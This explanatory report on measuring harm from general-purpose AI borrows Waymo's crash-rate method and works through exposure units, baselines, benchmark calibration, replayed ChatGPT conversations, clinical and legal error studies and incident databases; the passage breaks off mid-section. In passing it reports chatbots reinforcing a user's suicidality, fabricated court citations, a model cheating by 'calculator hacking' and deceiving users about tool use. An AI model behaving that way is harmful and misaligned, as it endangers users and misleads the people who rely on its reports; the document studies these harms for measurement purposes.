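# Measuring harm from general-purpose AI without a fixed task or a crash rate

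## How driving safety became a rate

General-purpose AI is AI that people use for many tasks its maker did not specify in advance. Most people use it as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers in conversation and leaves any action to the person. One user may ask for a cover letter and another may ask what a blood test means. If a developer gives the same kind of AI tools to take actions itself, such as running code or sending messages, it becomes an agent. An assistant may cause harm by giving dangerous medical advice, and an agent by deleting files that its user needed. It is still largely unknown how often this happens and whether people would come to less harm without the AI.

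Other technologies have a standard way of measuring harm. Researchers divide the number of harms by the amount of use and compare the result with the same figure for whatever the technology replaces. Among AI systems, automated cars have the most developed record of this kind, so they are the obvious standard for the others.

### What goes into the rate

A harm rate is the number of harm events divided by the exposure that could have produced them:

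harm rate = harm events / exposure

To compare an AI system with people doing the same job, researchers divide one rate by the other:

rate ratio = harm rate of the AI / harm rate of humans

A ratio of 1 means the AI and human rates are equal. A ratio of 0.2 means the AI causes or suffers harm at a fifth of the human rate, which companies usually express as "80% fewer" (1 minus the ratio, as a percentage).

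These formulas require a defined task, a harm event, a measure of exposure, and a baseline. The task must be the same for the AI and the humans. The harm event is an outcome defined precisely enough that two people would count it the same way. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, which for cars is distance. The baseline is the harm rate of whatever the AI is compared with, here human drivers.

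Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes the whole comparison as "4 simple counts": crashes and miles for the automated cars, and crashes and miles for the benchmark. None of the counts needs to measure the task, because every mile on either side is a mile of driving.

Exposure, such as miles driven, is the easiest part of a rate to overlook. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), compares the mix of crash types between ADS and human drivers without using mileage. This lets it cover every company that files crash reports, but it can't measure crash rates. Suppose that intersections account for 10% of a fleet's crashes and 25% of human crashes. Without mileage, we can't tell whether the fleet is very good at intersections or ordinary at intersections and terrible at everything else.

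### Waymo's record, worked through

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 95%. The unrounded reduction is 94.8%, so the expected number for human drivers is 55 / 0.948, or about 58, and Waymo's cars had about 3. The rate ratio is 3 / 58, or roughly 0.05.

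The same arithmetic works city by city.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Expected crashes at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.39 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 |

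Waymo publishes the miles and the human rates. The last two columns are calculated from those figures and Waymo's percentage reductions. The cities add up to 57 instead of 58 because Waymo rounds its rates.

The previous edition of the data, which ran to March 2026, covered 220.6 million Waymo miles and showed 94% fewer serious-injury crashes (47 fewer). That implies about 50 expected crashes and, again, 3 observed. The reduction rose from 94% to 95% because the expected number grew while the observed number apparently stayed at 3.

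Chance could easily have made the count one or seven instead of three. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, an observed 3 is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 (the 95% confidence interval). Compared with 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. So the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than "95%" suggests.

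Rates for less severe outcomes are more certain because those outcomes are more common. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury is 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for the benchmark, a ratio of 0.18. That is 841 fewer crashes than expected, from which Waymo concluded in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided an injury. Those people can't be identified, because 841 is the expected count minus the observed count, so its accuracy depends on the expected count.

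The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, ran its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

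IIHS had to decide which crashes to count before it could calculate a crash rate. Operators of automated cars must report minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report to the police. IIHS therefore reviewed 736 reported crashes and kept only the 22% that it judged a reasonable person would have reported. It could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage and other companies are not required to.

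### Matching the human benchmark

In the table above, human drivers in San Francisco have serious crashes at almost four times the rate of human drivers in Phoenix, so the choice of benchmark changes the result. If Waymo had compared all 271.3 million miles with the Phoenix rate, it would have expected about 27 serious crashes, and the three observed would be an 89% reduction. With the San Francisco rate, it would have expected about 106, and the reduction would be 97%.

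Waymo builds its human benchmark from driving that resembles its own. It starts with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, then keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. Dense parts of a city have higher crash rates than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each small area by the miles its cars drive there. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police.

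Human and automated crash rates must also use the same unit. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. If an automated car travels 100 miles and collides with somebody outside its fleet, that is one crash per 100 miles. The automated car looks twice as dangerous, although each of the three drivers had one collision in 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles for both humans and automated cars removes this discrepancy. In national US figures for 2022, it changes the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

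Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a driver who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo adds one to Waymo's total. This spares researchers from having to decide who caused each collision. The human benchmark includes blameless drivers too, so the difference between the two rates reflects any effect the automated car has on crashes.

These comparisons assume that the right baseline is the average driver on the road today. Waymo chose that baseline because it shows the effect on the status quo, but there are others. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports insurance data covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those of the overall driving population and 90% lower than those of people driving the newest cars with modern driver assistance. Sober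 drivers with their eyes on the road would be an even stricter baseline, but nobody records how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

The matching is possible because each automated car has an operational design domain, the set of places, roads, weather and speeds in which it is designed to drive. The company decides in advance where its cars go, so researchers can look up how humans fare in the same places. The result applies only within that domain. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little or no snow, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways or in winter conditions.

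The domains in which driverless cars operate also change. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that in November 2026 California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway driving after its cars had repeatedly entered restricted areas, including a construction zone, and that the company paused freeway rides in its other markets. The surface-street figures were no help in that decision, but they stated clearly which driving they described, so readers could tell that they didn't apply to freeways.

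### Why rare harms need so many miles

Waymo publishes no separate rate for deaths and instead counts them in its serious-injury category. It says its cars have driven too few miles for a separate rate, though the total is more than 270 million. A calculation from 2016 explains why that isn't enough. At the time, automated cars were still experimental, and Google's test fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles.

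In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far automated cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock began with the most favourable case, in which the automated cars kill nobody during the test.

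Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Now suppose the cars are really no safer than people, so that F is 0.0000000109. A long enough run without a death would then be a surprising piece of luck. To claim 95% confidence, the test must be so long that cars this dangerous would complete it without a death only 5% of the time:

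Rⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

The top of that fraction is about −3.0. For a very small F, ln(R) is almost exactly −F. So the whole thing reduces to a rule that fits on the back of an envelope:

n ≈ 3.0 / F = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. The same formula gives much shorter distances for more frequent harms, 3.9 million miles for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and 1.6 million for reported crashes (190 per 100 million).

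It is unrealistic to assume that the cars will cause no deaths, and after a single death they would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. To estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, a researcher must observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles. Smaller improvements in rare harms are practically impossible to detect. If the cars are only 5% safer, showing it takes 215 billion miles, a figure Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

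*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticized RAND and two car-industry models for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposed a method for samples with zero to ten fatal crashes. This criticism matters less for the figure of 8.8 billion miles, which is based on 96 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a fair approximation.

A deeper complaint is that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that developers take abundant precautions before a car reaches the road, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. This seems right as an account of how engineers reason, but much of the case for safety then rests on the earlier evidence, which somebody has to judge without a rate.

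As Waymo's mileage grew, harms became measurable in the order the formula predicts, from most common to rarest. In 2016, an outside comparison of Google's fleet at 1.3 million miles was inconclusive about injuries. By 2024, a study at 7.1 million miles found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. Serious injuries became measurable as the mileage grew into the tens and hundreds of millions. Deaths are not yet measurable. Waymo's total has almost reached RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and it uses the 2013 national death rate for all vehicles on all roads, which is not a matched benchmark for city streets in 2026.

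The formula also applies to AI assistants. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant causes some grave harm less than once in every 10 million conversations, evaluators would need three times that number, 30 million conversations, without a case. Popular assistants have enough users for that, but confirming that there were no cases would mean finding out what happened after each conversation. A serious car crash, by contrast, leaves a police report.

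### The same four parts for an assistant

Each part of the driving rate raises a question when the system is an assistant instead of a car.

- Task: driving is one activity, and the operational design domain says where it takes place. An assistant may help with a wedding speech and a drug dosage within the same minute. Which of its uses belong together in one rate, and who decides?
- Harm event: two people looking at a crash report will agree that an airbag went off. Would they also agree that an answer was harmful, if the user ignored it, or followed it and felt worse a month later for reasons that may have nothing to do with it?
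- Exposure: a mile is a mile for every driver. Should a harm rate for assistants count users, conversations, messages or hours, given that one person asks a single question a year and another talks to the assistant every night?
- Baseline: a Waymo passenger would otherwise have travelled with a human at the wheel. What would the assistant's user have done otherwise: asked a doctor, searched the web, or let the matter drop?

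## What to count as exposure when the task is not fixed

Miles work as a measure of exposure for cars because every driver covers them, and researchers who know where the cars went can adjust for riskier miles. AI assistants have no equivalent unit. A request to shorten an email and a question about combining two medicines each count as one message, but a wrong answer to the second could put someone in hospital. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that leaving exposure out doesn't help either. If reports of harm double, we can't tell from the count alone whether the assistant has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention.

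### Users, messages, conversations, hours and tool calls

The choice of unit can change the direction of a trend. Suppose 1,000 people each send an assistant 10 messages a week, and 5 of them come to harm. A year later the same 1,000 people each send 40 messages a week, and 10 come to harm. The rate per user has doubled, from 5 to 10 per 1,000, while the rate per message has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25 per 1,000. Both calculations are correct, and which one matters depends on how the harm comes about.

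Counting users suits harms to a person as a whole, such as suicide or emotional dependence on an assistant. Health statistics also count people, so a per-user rate is the easiest to compare with figures for the general population. But it gives every user the same weight, even though some use the assistant more or are far more vulnerable than others. It also depends on who counts as a user. Dividing the same number of harms by monthly users gives a lower rate than dividing by weekly users.

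Messages are a better unit for harms that a single answer can contain, such as a wrong dose or an invented court case, but they work badly for harms that build up over time. Somebody who develops a delusion over 3,000 messages adds one harm to the numerator and 3,000 messages to the denominator. The rate also falls if the assistant starts asking more follow-up questions, because people then send more messages to finish the same task. OpenAI's per-user and per-message figures for the same mental-health problem differ for similar reasons.

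A conversation, like a car journey, usually has a purpose, a beginning and an end. It is a natural unit for advice, where a person asks a question, adds details and then decides what to do. However, users decide when to start a new conversation, and some keep one going for months. Many assistants also remember earlier conversations, so a harmful pattern can run through twenty short chats that each look fine.

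Hours of use are a good measure of exposure to harms that come from the time itself, such as lost sleep or less contact with friends. They are misleading for most other harms, because a faster assistant can give the same bad advice in half the time. Agents also make hours harder to count, since an agent may work for six hours while its user is asleep.

For agents, the closest equivalent to a mile driven is the tool call, a single action such as reading a file or sending an email. Software logs every call, and an agent can't delete or send anything without one. But reading a file counts the same as deleting one, and agents differ in how finely they divide their work. Suppose an agent deletes something important in one of every 100 tasks. At 10 calls per task, that is one harm per 1,000 calls. If the next version makes 50 calls per task and does the same damage, the rate drops to one per 5,000.

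None of these units works when the person at risk isn't the user. If criminals clone voices with AI to defraud people, the exposed population is everyone they might call. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating this population by combining census data on age with surveys of how many people encounter scams.

Mengesha and colleagues generally advise writing down a precise question before choosing a unit. The question should specify who or what is at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period. In their worked example, the exposure is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from an AI about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event is that the AI encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year. This keeps billions of conversations about recipes and spreadsheets out of the denominator, but someone must estimate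 how many relevant conversations took place. Mengesha and colleagues accept rough estimates from partial sources, but recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

### Products with an intended purpose

Regulators often avoid the problem by asking what a product is for. A company that sells a medical device in the EU must state the device's intended purpose, and American law has a similar concept called intended use. A maker of blood glucose meters can count readings and compare them with a laboratory's because people use the meters to measure glucose. The stated purpose plays much the same role as an automated car's operational design domain.

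The EU's AI Act treats many AI systems as high-risk because of their intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. This purpose can be used to choose a unit of exposure, which for a hiring tool is the number of applicants. General-purpose models have no such purpose, and the Act has separate rules for them that depend on a model's capabilities and reach.

The split affects who has to report harm. Mengesha and colleagues explain that both the company that provides a high-risk system and the organization that deploys it must report serious incidents. For general-purpose models with "systemic risk", only the provider must report them, and it may know little about the task the person was doing.

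In mental health, how people use AI can differ greatly from any stated purpose. By May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder. People still use general-purpose assistants heavily for mental-health support, but there is no regulated product whose uses could be counted.

### When the mix of uses changes

Suppose people use an assistant for only two things, coding and personal advice, and we somehow know how often each leads to harm. Over a year, the developer halves both harm rates, and people start asking for more personal advice.

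| Task | Share of use, before | Harm rate, before | Share of use, after | Harm rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 0.01% | 70% | 0.005% |
| Personal advice | 10% | 1% | 30% | 0.5% |
| All use | 100% | 0.109% | 100% | 0.154% |

The overall harm rate before is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%. The rate after is 0.7 × 0.005% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 0.1535%. In a million conversations, that is 1,090 harms before and 1,535 after, a rise of 41%, although the harm rate for each task has halved. At these halved rates, the overall rate is higher than before whenever personal advice makes up more than about 21% of use.

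The reverse can happen too. A developer could lower its total by marketing the assistant to programmers, without making a single answer safer.

In general, the overall rate is a weighted sum. If w is the share of use that goes to a task and r is the harm rate for that task, then:

overall rate = (w₁ × r₁) + (w₂ × r₂) + … + (wₙ × rₙ)

Stratification fixes this by dividing use into groups and measuring each one separately. Analysts can then compare the groups one by one, or combine them using the same weights in both years. Applying the new rates to the old 90/10 mix gives 0.0545%, half the original total. Applying the old rates to the new 70/30 mix gives 0.307%. Demographers make the same kind of adjustment when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

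We need the adjusted figure to judge whether the assistant improved and the unadjusted one to know how much harm there was, so a developer that publishes only one leaves out something important. Even with both, we can't tell whether the extra 445 harms would have happened without the assistant, because that depends on where those people would otherwise have gone for advice.

### Multiplying test results by real use

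The weighted sum requires both weights and rates. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, supply something like the rates. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly on a pass-or-fail percentage, which doesn't account for how often people make the requests being tested.

Yu and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the two:

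calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model declines to answer. Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the same category as those prompts. The formula was applied to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, using refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot.

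| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected unsafe answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The model fails about 7 times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but the expected number of unsafe answers is about 820 times as high. The last column is recalculated because two of the products in Yu and colleagues' paper are wrong. Yu and colleagues give about 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't match their own inputs and reverses the order they describe in the text.

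This improves on a list of refusal rates, but it is still not a harm rate. An adult who asks for an erotic story and gets one may be no worse off, while one bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. The formula also assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's prompts, which is doubtful because a single label can cover very different requests. Yu and colleagues cite work in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" divided into groups such as planning an attack and role-playing a story. They also acknowledge that WildChat's users are not a representative sample, and they present the figures as a demonstration.

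The same paper extends the method to American teenagers who ask assistants about mental health. It multiplies an estimated 5.4 million such teenagers by an assumed number of conversations a month, each company's share of use and the prevalence of each problem. In scenarios about a suicide attempt that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the calculation gives ChatGPT 59% of use and Claude 3%.

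A burden like this is a total, so it does not rank models by safety. The published figures imply about 46,200 monthly interactions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5, or about 20 times as many for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its burden per interaction is therefore lower. The total helps decide where a fix would help the most people, but someone choosing an assistant for their child needs the burden per interaction.

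Each step from a test score towards real harm adds another factor, and some of the factors are guesses. For copyright, Yu and colleagues multiply a 0.6% failure rate, a 1% share of requests meant to get around safeguards, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, 3.65 million requests a year and average damages of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year for a platform with 1,000 daily users, which they round to $10,000. But the 1% covers attempts of every kind, because they had no figure for copyright attempts alone.

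### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to skip the categories and test the model on a sample of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer. A third model then labelled the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. Because the sample comes from real traffic, each kind of request appears roughly as often as it does in real use, and nobody has to estimate weights.

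Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts after each model's release, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming its rates would match the previous model's, although they were better for the behaviours that changed most.

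The study also tested a method close to the one Yu and colleagues propose, using OpenAI's set of especially difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For behaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. This suggests that a model's failure rate on hard prompts is a poor guide to its failure rate on ordinary ones, which is a problem for any formula that starts with a benchmark score.

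Changes in use mattered less than flaws in the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently in the replay. With a perfect simulation, the shift from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. That is much smaller than a 21-fold error, but large enough to hide a model becoming twice as safe. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed when a new model replaced it. Some of that variation may come from changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models, so we can't attribute it all to users.

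Sampling user messages at random also determines the unit of exposure. Someone who sends 500 messages is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who sends one, so the result is a rate per answer and a poor measure of how many people encounter a problem.

### Two tasks with measured error rates

Stratification needs an error rate for each task, and researchers have measured one for a few tasks. The measured rates depend heavily on what counts as an error.

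Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. In early 2025 it randomly assigned about half its clinicians to use AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads a patient's record as the clinician fills it in and gives a red, yellow or green response. A clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can ignore the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits, with and without the tool, across 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

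Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error every 18 visits and about one treatment error every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

These rates have a clear unit, the patient visit, and a comparison group. The harm event is much less clear. Two physicians rated the same visit in 1,387 cases, and their agreement on whether the visit contained an error was only fair, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and helped to write the paper. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a gap that could easily be chance.

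*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomized trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the clinicians' notes and treatment plans as better with the tool.

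The same tool in the same network of clinics has a treatment error rate of roughly 49% or a treatment failure rate of roughly 2%, depending on which event is counted. Patients often recover after a poor prescription and sometimes get worse after a good one. Agweyu and colleagues say the choice of main outcome for a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care remains an open question, since a measure for one disease misses most of what the tool does. Deaths and hospital admissions would be the most meaningful outcomes, but detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

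Legal citations are easier to judge because a court case either exists or doesn't. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, each of which had been the default for free users. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in legal databases and counted one as fabricated if the case did not exist or had a different name. The earliest models, from 2023, fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

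The choice of unit matters even for an error as simple as a fabricated citation. Eight models and 92 prompts make 736 documents, so each has about 11 citations on average. If fabrications were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 13% chance of containing at least one at GPT-4o's rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%. Newer models also cite more cases per document. At the same 6.57% rate, going from 11 citations to 20 would raise the chance to 74%. A developer comparing two models would probably look at the rate per citation, but a judge checking a brief needs to know whether the document contains any fabrications.

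Liu and colleagues chose prompts that resemble filings in which courts had already found fabrications, so 6.57% isn't the rate for all legal questions. They also identified more than 1,000 real court filings with fabricated citations, but that count can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI.

### Where stratification fails

In both examples, somebody fixed the task before counting anything. Penda turned a general-purpose model into a tool for patient visits, and Liu and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves. Ordinary use of an assistant is not labeled by task.

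The task can change during a conversation. Someone might ask for help with a program, mention that they are about to lose their job, and end up talking about suicide. If we label the conversation by its first message, a death that follows counts as a harm from coding. If we label each message separately, we assign the harm to whichever message seems most relevant and count the earlier ones as safe exposure for coding, even though the person had stopped caring about the program.

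New uses are even harder to measure, because there is no harm rate for a task nobody has thought of. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test known risks with known triggers, and only 2 look for risks nobody has anticipated. Searching replayed conversations can help. Williams and colleagues report that this would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But their sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, where people may well use the assistant differently.

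Long conversations are a problem because most tests cover only one answer. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed consist of isolated exchanges. Williams and colleagues also judged one answer at a time, and in their early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That is reassuring about misbehaviour that shows up in one answer, but less so about the suicides that news outlets have reported since 2024, in which people had often confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages.

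Dividing use into more groups also leaves less data in each. To show that a harm is rarer than one in 10 million within a single task, the 30 million conversations needed must all come from that task. If the task makes up 0.1% of use, the assistant must have 30 billion conversations in total.

Finally, the weighted sum assumes that we can add the harms together, but a fabricated citation, a deleted folder and a suicide have no common unit. One solution is to weight harms by severity, as Yu and colleagues do for teenagers' mental health. Experts gave the four levels of a clinical scale weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the total depends on their judgement that a second-level case is a quarter as bad as a third-level one. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

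The alternative is to report each harm separately, as Waymo does when it publishes one rate for serious injuries and another for all injuries. Waymo needs only a few rates because cars can hurt people in a limited number of ways. An AI developer that published a rate for every task and every kind of harm would have hundreds, many based on too few cases to be informative.

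## Classifying harms and counting reported incidents

Crash researchers start with police reports, but there is no exact equivalent for general-purpose AI. The nearest substitutes are harm taxonomies, which sort harms into kinds, and incident databases, which collect reported cases, mostly from the news. Evaluators can use taxonomies to decide which harms to look for, and databases to show that some of those harms have occurred.

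### One death in three taxonomies

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes a catalogue of 1,725 AI risks that researchers at MIT maintain, drawn from 74 existing frameworks. The catalogue classifies risks by cause, meaning whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after release. It also classifies them by effect, into seven domains such as privacy and misinformation. The total counts entries in documents, so a risk that dozens of frameworks mention may never have harmed anyone.

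The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a shorter list of harms. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four: harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard.

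The third list, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, has ten types of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial and environmental harm, malicious content, differential treatment, and harm to civil rights, democracy and privacy. The tracker adapted these types from work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and rates each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

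Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes a lawsuit filed in January 2026 alleging that ChatGPT reinforced and romanticized a Colorado man's suicidality before his death in November 2025.

- In the MIT repository, the harm came after release. Its cause could be the AI, which wrote the messages, or a human, since the man took his own life. The best domain is probably human-computer interaction, but someone who sees the messages as a malfunction could choose system failures.
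- Under the OECD definition, the death is harm to health. It is an incident only if ChatGPT directly or indirectly led to it, which is what the lawsuit has to establish.
- In the tracker, the death is physical harm. None of the ten types is psychological harm, so if the man had survived after months of despair, his case would have no obvious place.

Each taxonomy has a category that fits the case, but none shows how many similar deaths have occurred or how to compare this one with a leak of a million medical records. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* acknowledges that some harms, including psychological ones, are harder to quantify than financial losses.

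### How cases get into the databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection that depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that it held 1,460 incidents by May 2026. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happen to read.

Human editors then decide what qualifies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Allegations are enough, so the Colorado lawsuit has an entry.

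A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, that is a near miss, but if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. These rules are sensible for an archive of harm, but they mean the database can't be used to measure how often safeguards succeed.

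The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models from OpenAI sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, and check whether each new event is already in the monitor. The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. A death, the lawsuit that follows and a settlement a year later could therefore be counted as three incidents.

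By May 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents, over six times as many as the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues think the two use much of the same news, so much of the gap probably comes from how they collect it. The OECD also changed the monitor's method by introducing the language models in November 2024. It then began reclassifying older events, so comparisons with earlier years won't be reliable until that work is finished.

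### From 2 to 12, or from 2 to 110,025

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases that fit their question about chatbots and self-harm in the US. They used a language model to search the AIID and to estimate how many instances of harm each entry represented.

| What was counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AIID entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
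| Harms the AIID entries represent | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
| OECD entries | 8 | 77 | about 10-fold |
| OECD individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Both AIID entries for 2024 were about individual suicides, but only six of the 12 for 2025 described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three others reported safety tests in which chatbots gave bad answers, and the remaining three were composite stories about a wider pattern. Two of the composites account for almost all of the harm count. One was an assessment of chatbot personas that appeared to promote harms including self-harm, and the other was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

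OpenAI's statement estimates how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT. This estimate measures exposure and includes people who got good answers, so it shouldn't be in a harm count.

The two threefold increases only weakly support each other, because both databases rely on the news and the numbers are tiny. If such cases were equally common in both years, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 6 would happen by chance about 29% of the time.

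People also disagree about which entries match a question. In a study by Mengesha and colleagues, agreement between human raters was 0.68 for chatbot entries and 0.56 for injuries involving automated vehicles, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are rough because each topic had only three or four raters, but they suggest that even physical injuries are hard to count from summaries of news stories.

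### Why the counts rise

Use, danger and reporting can each push a count up, and their effects multiply:

entries = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that reach the database

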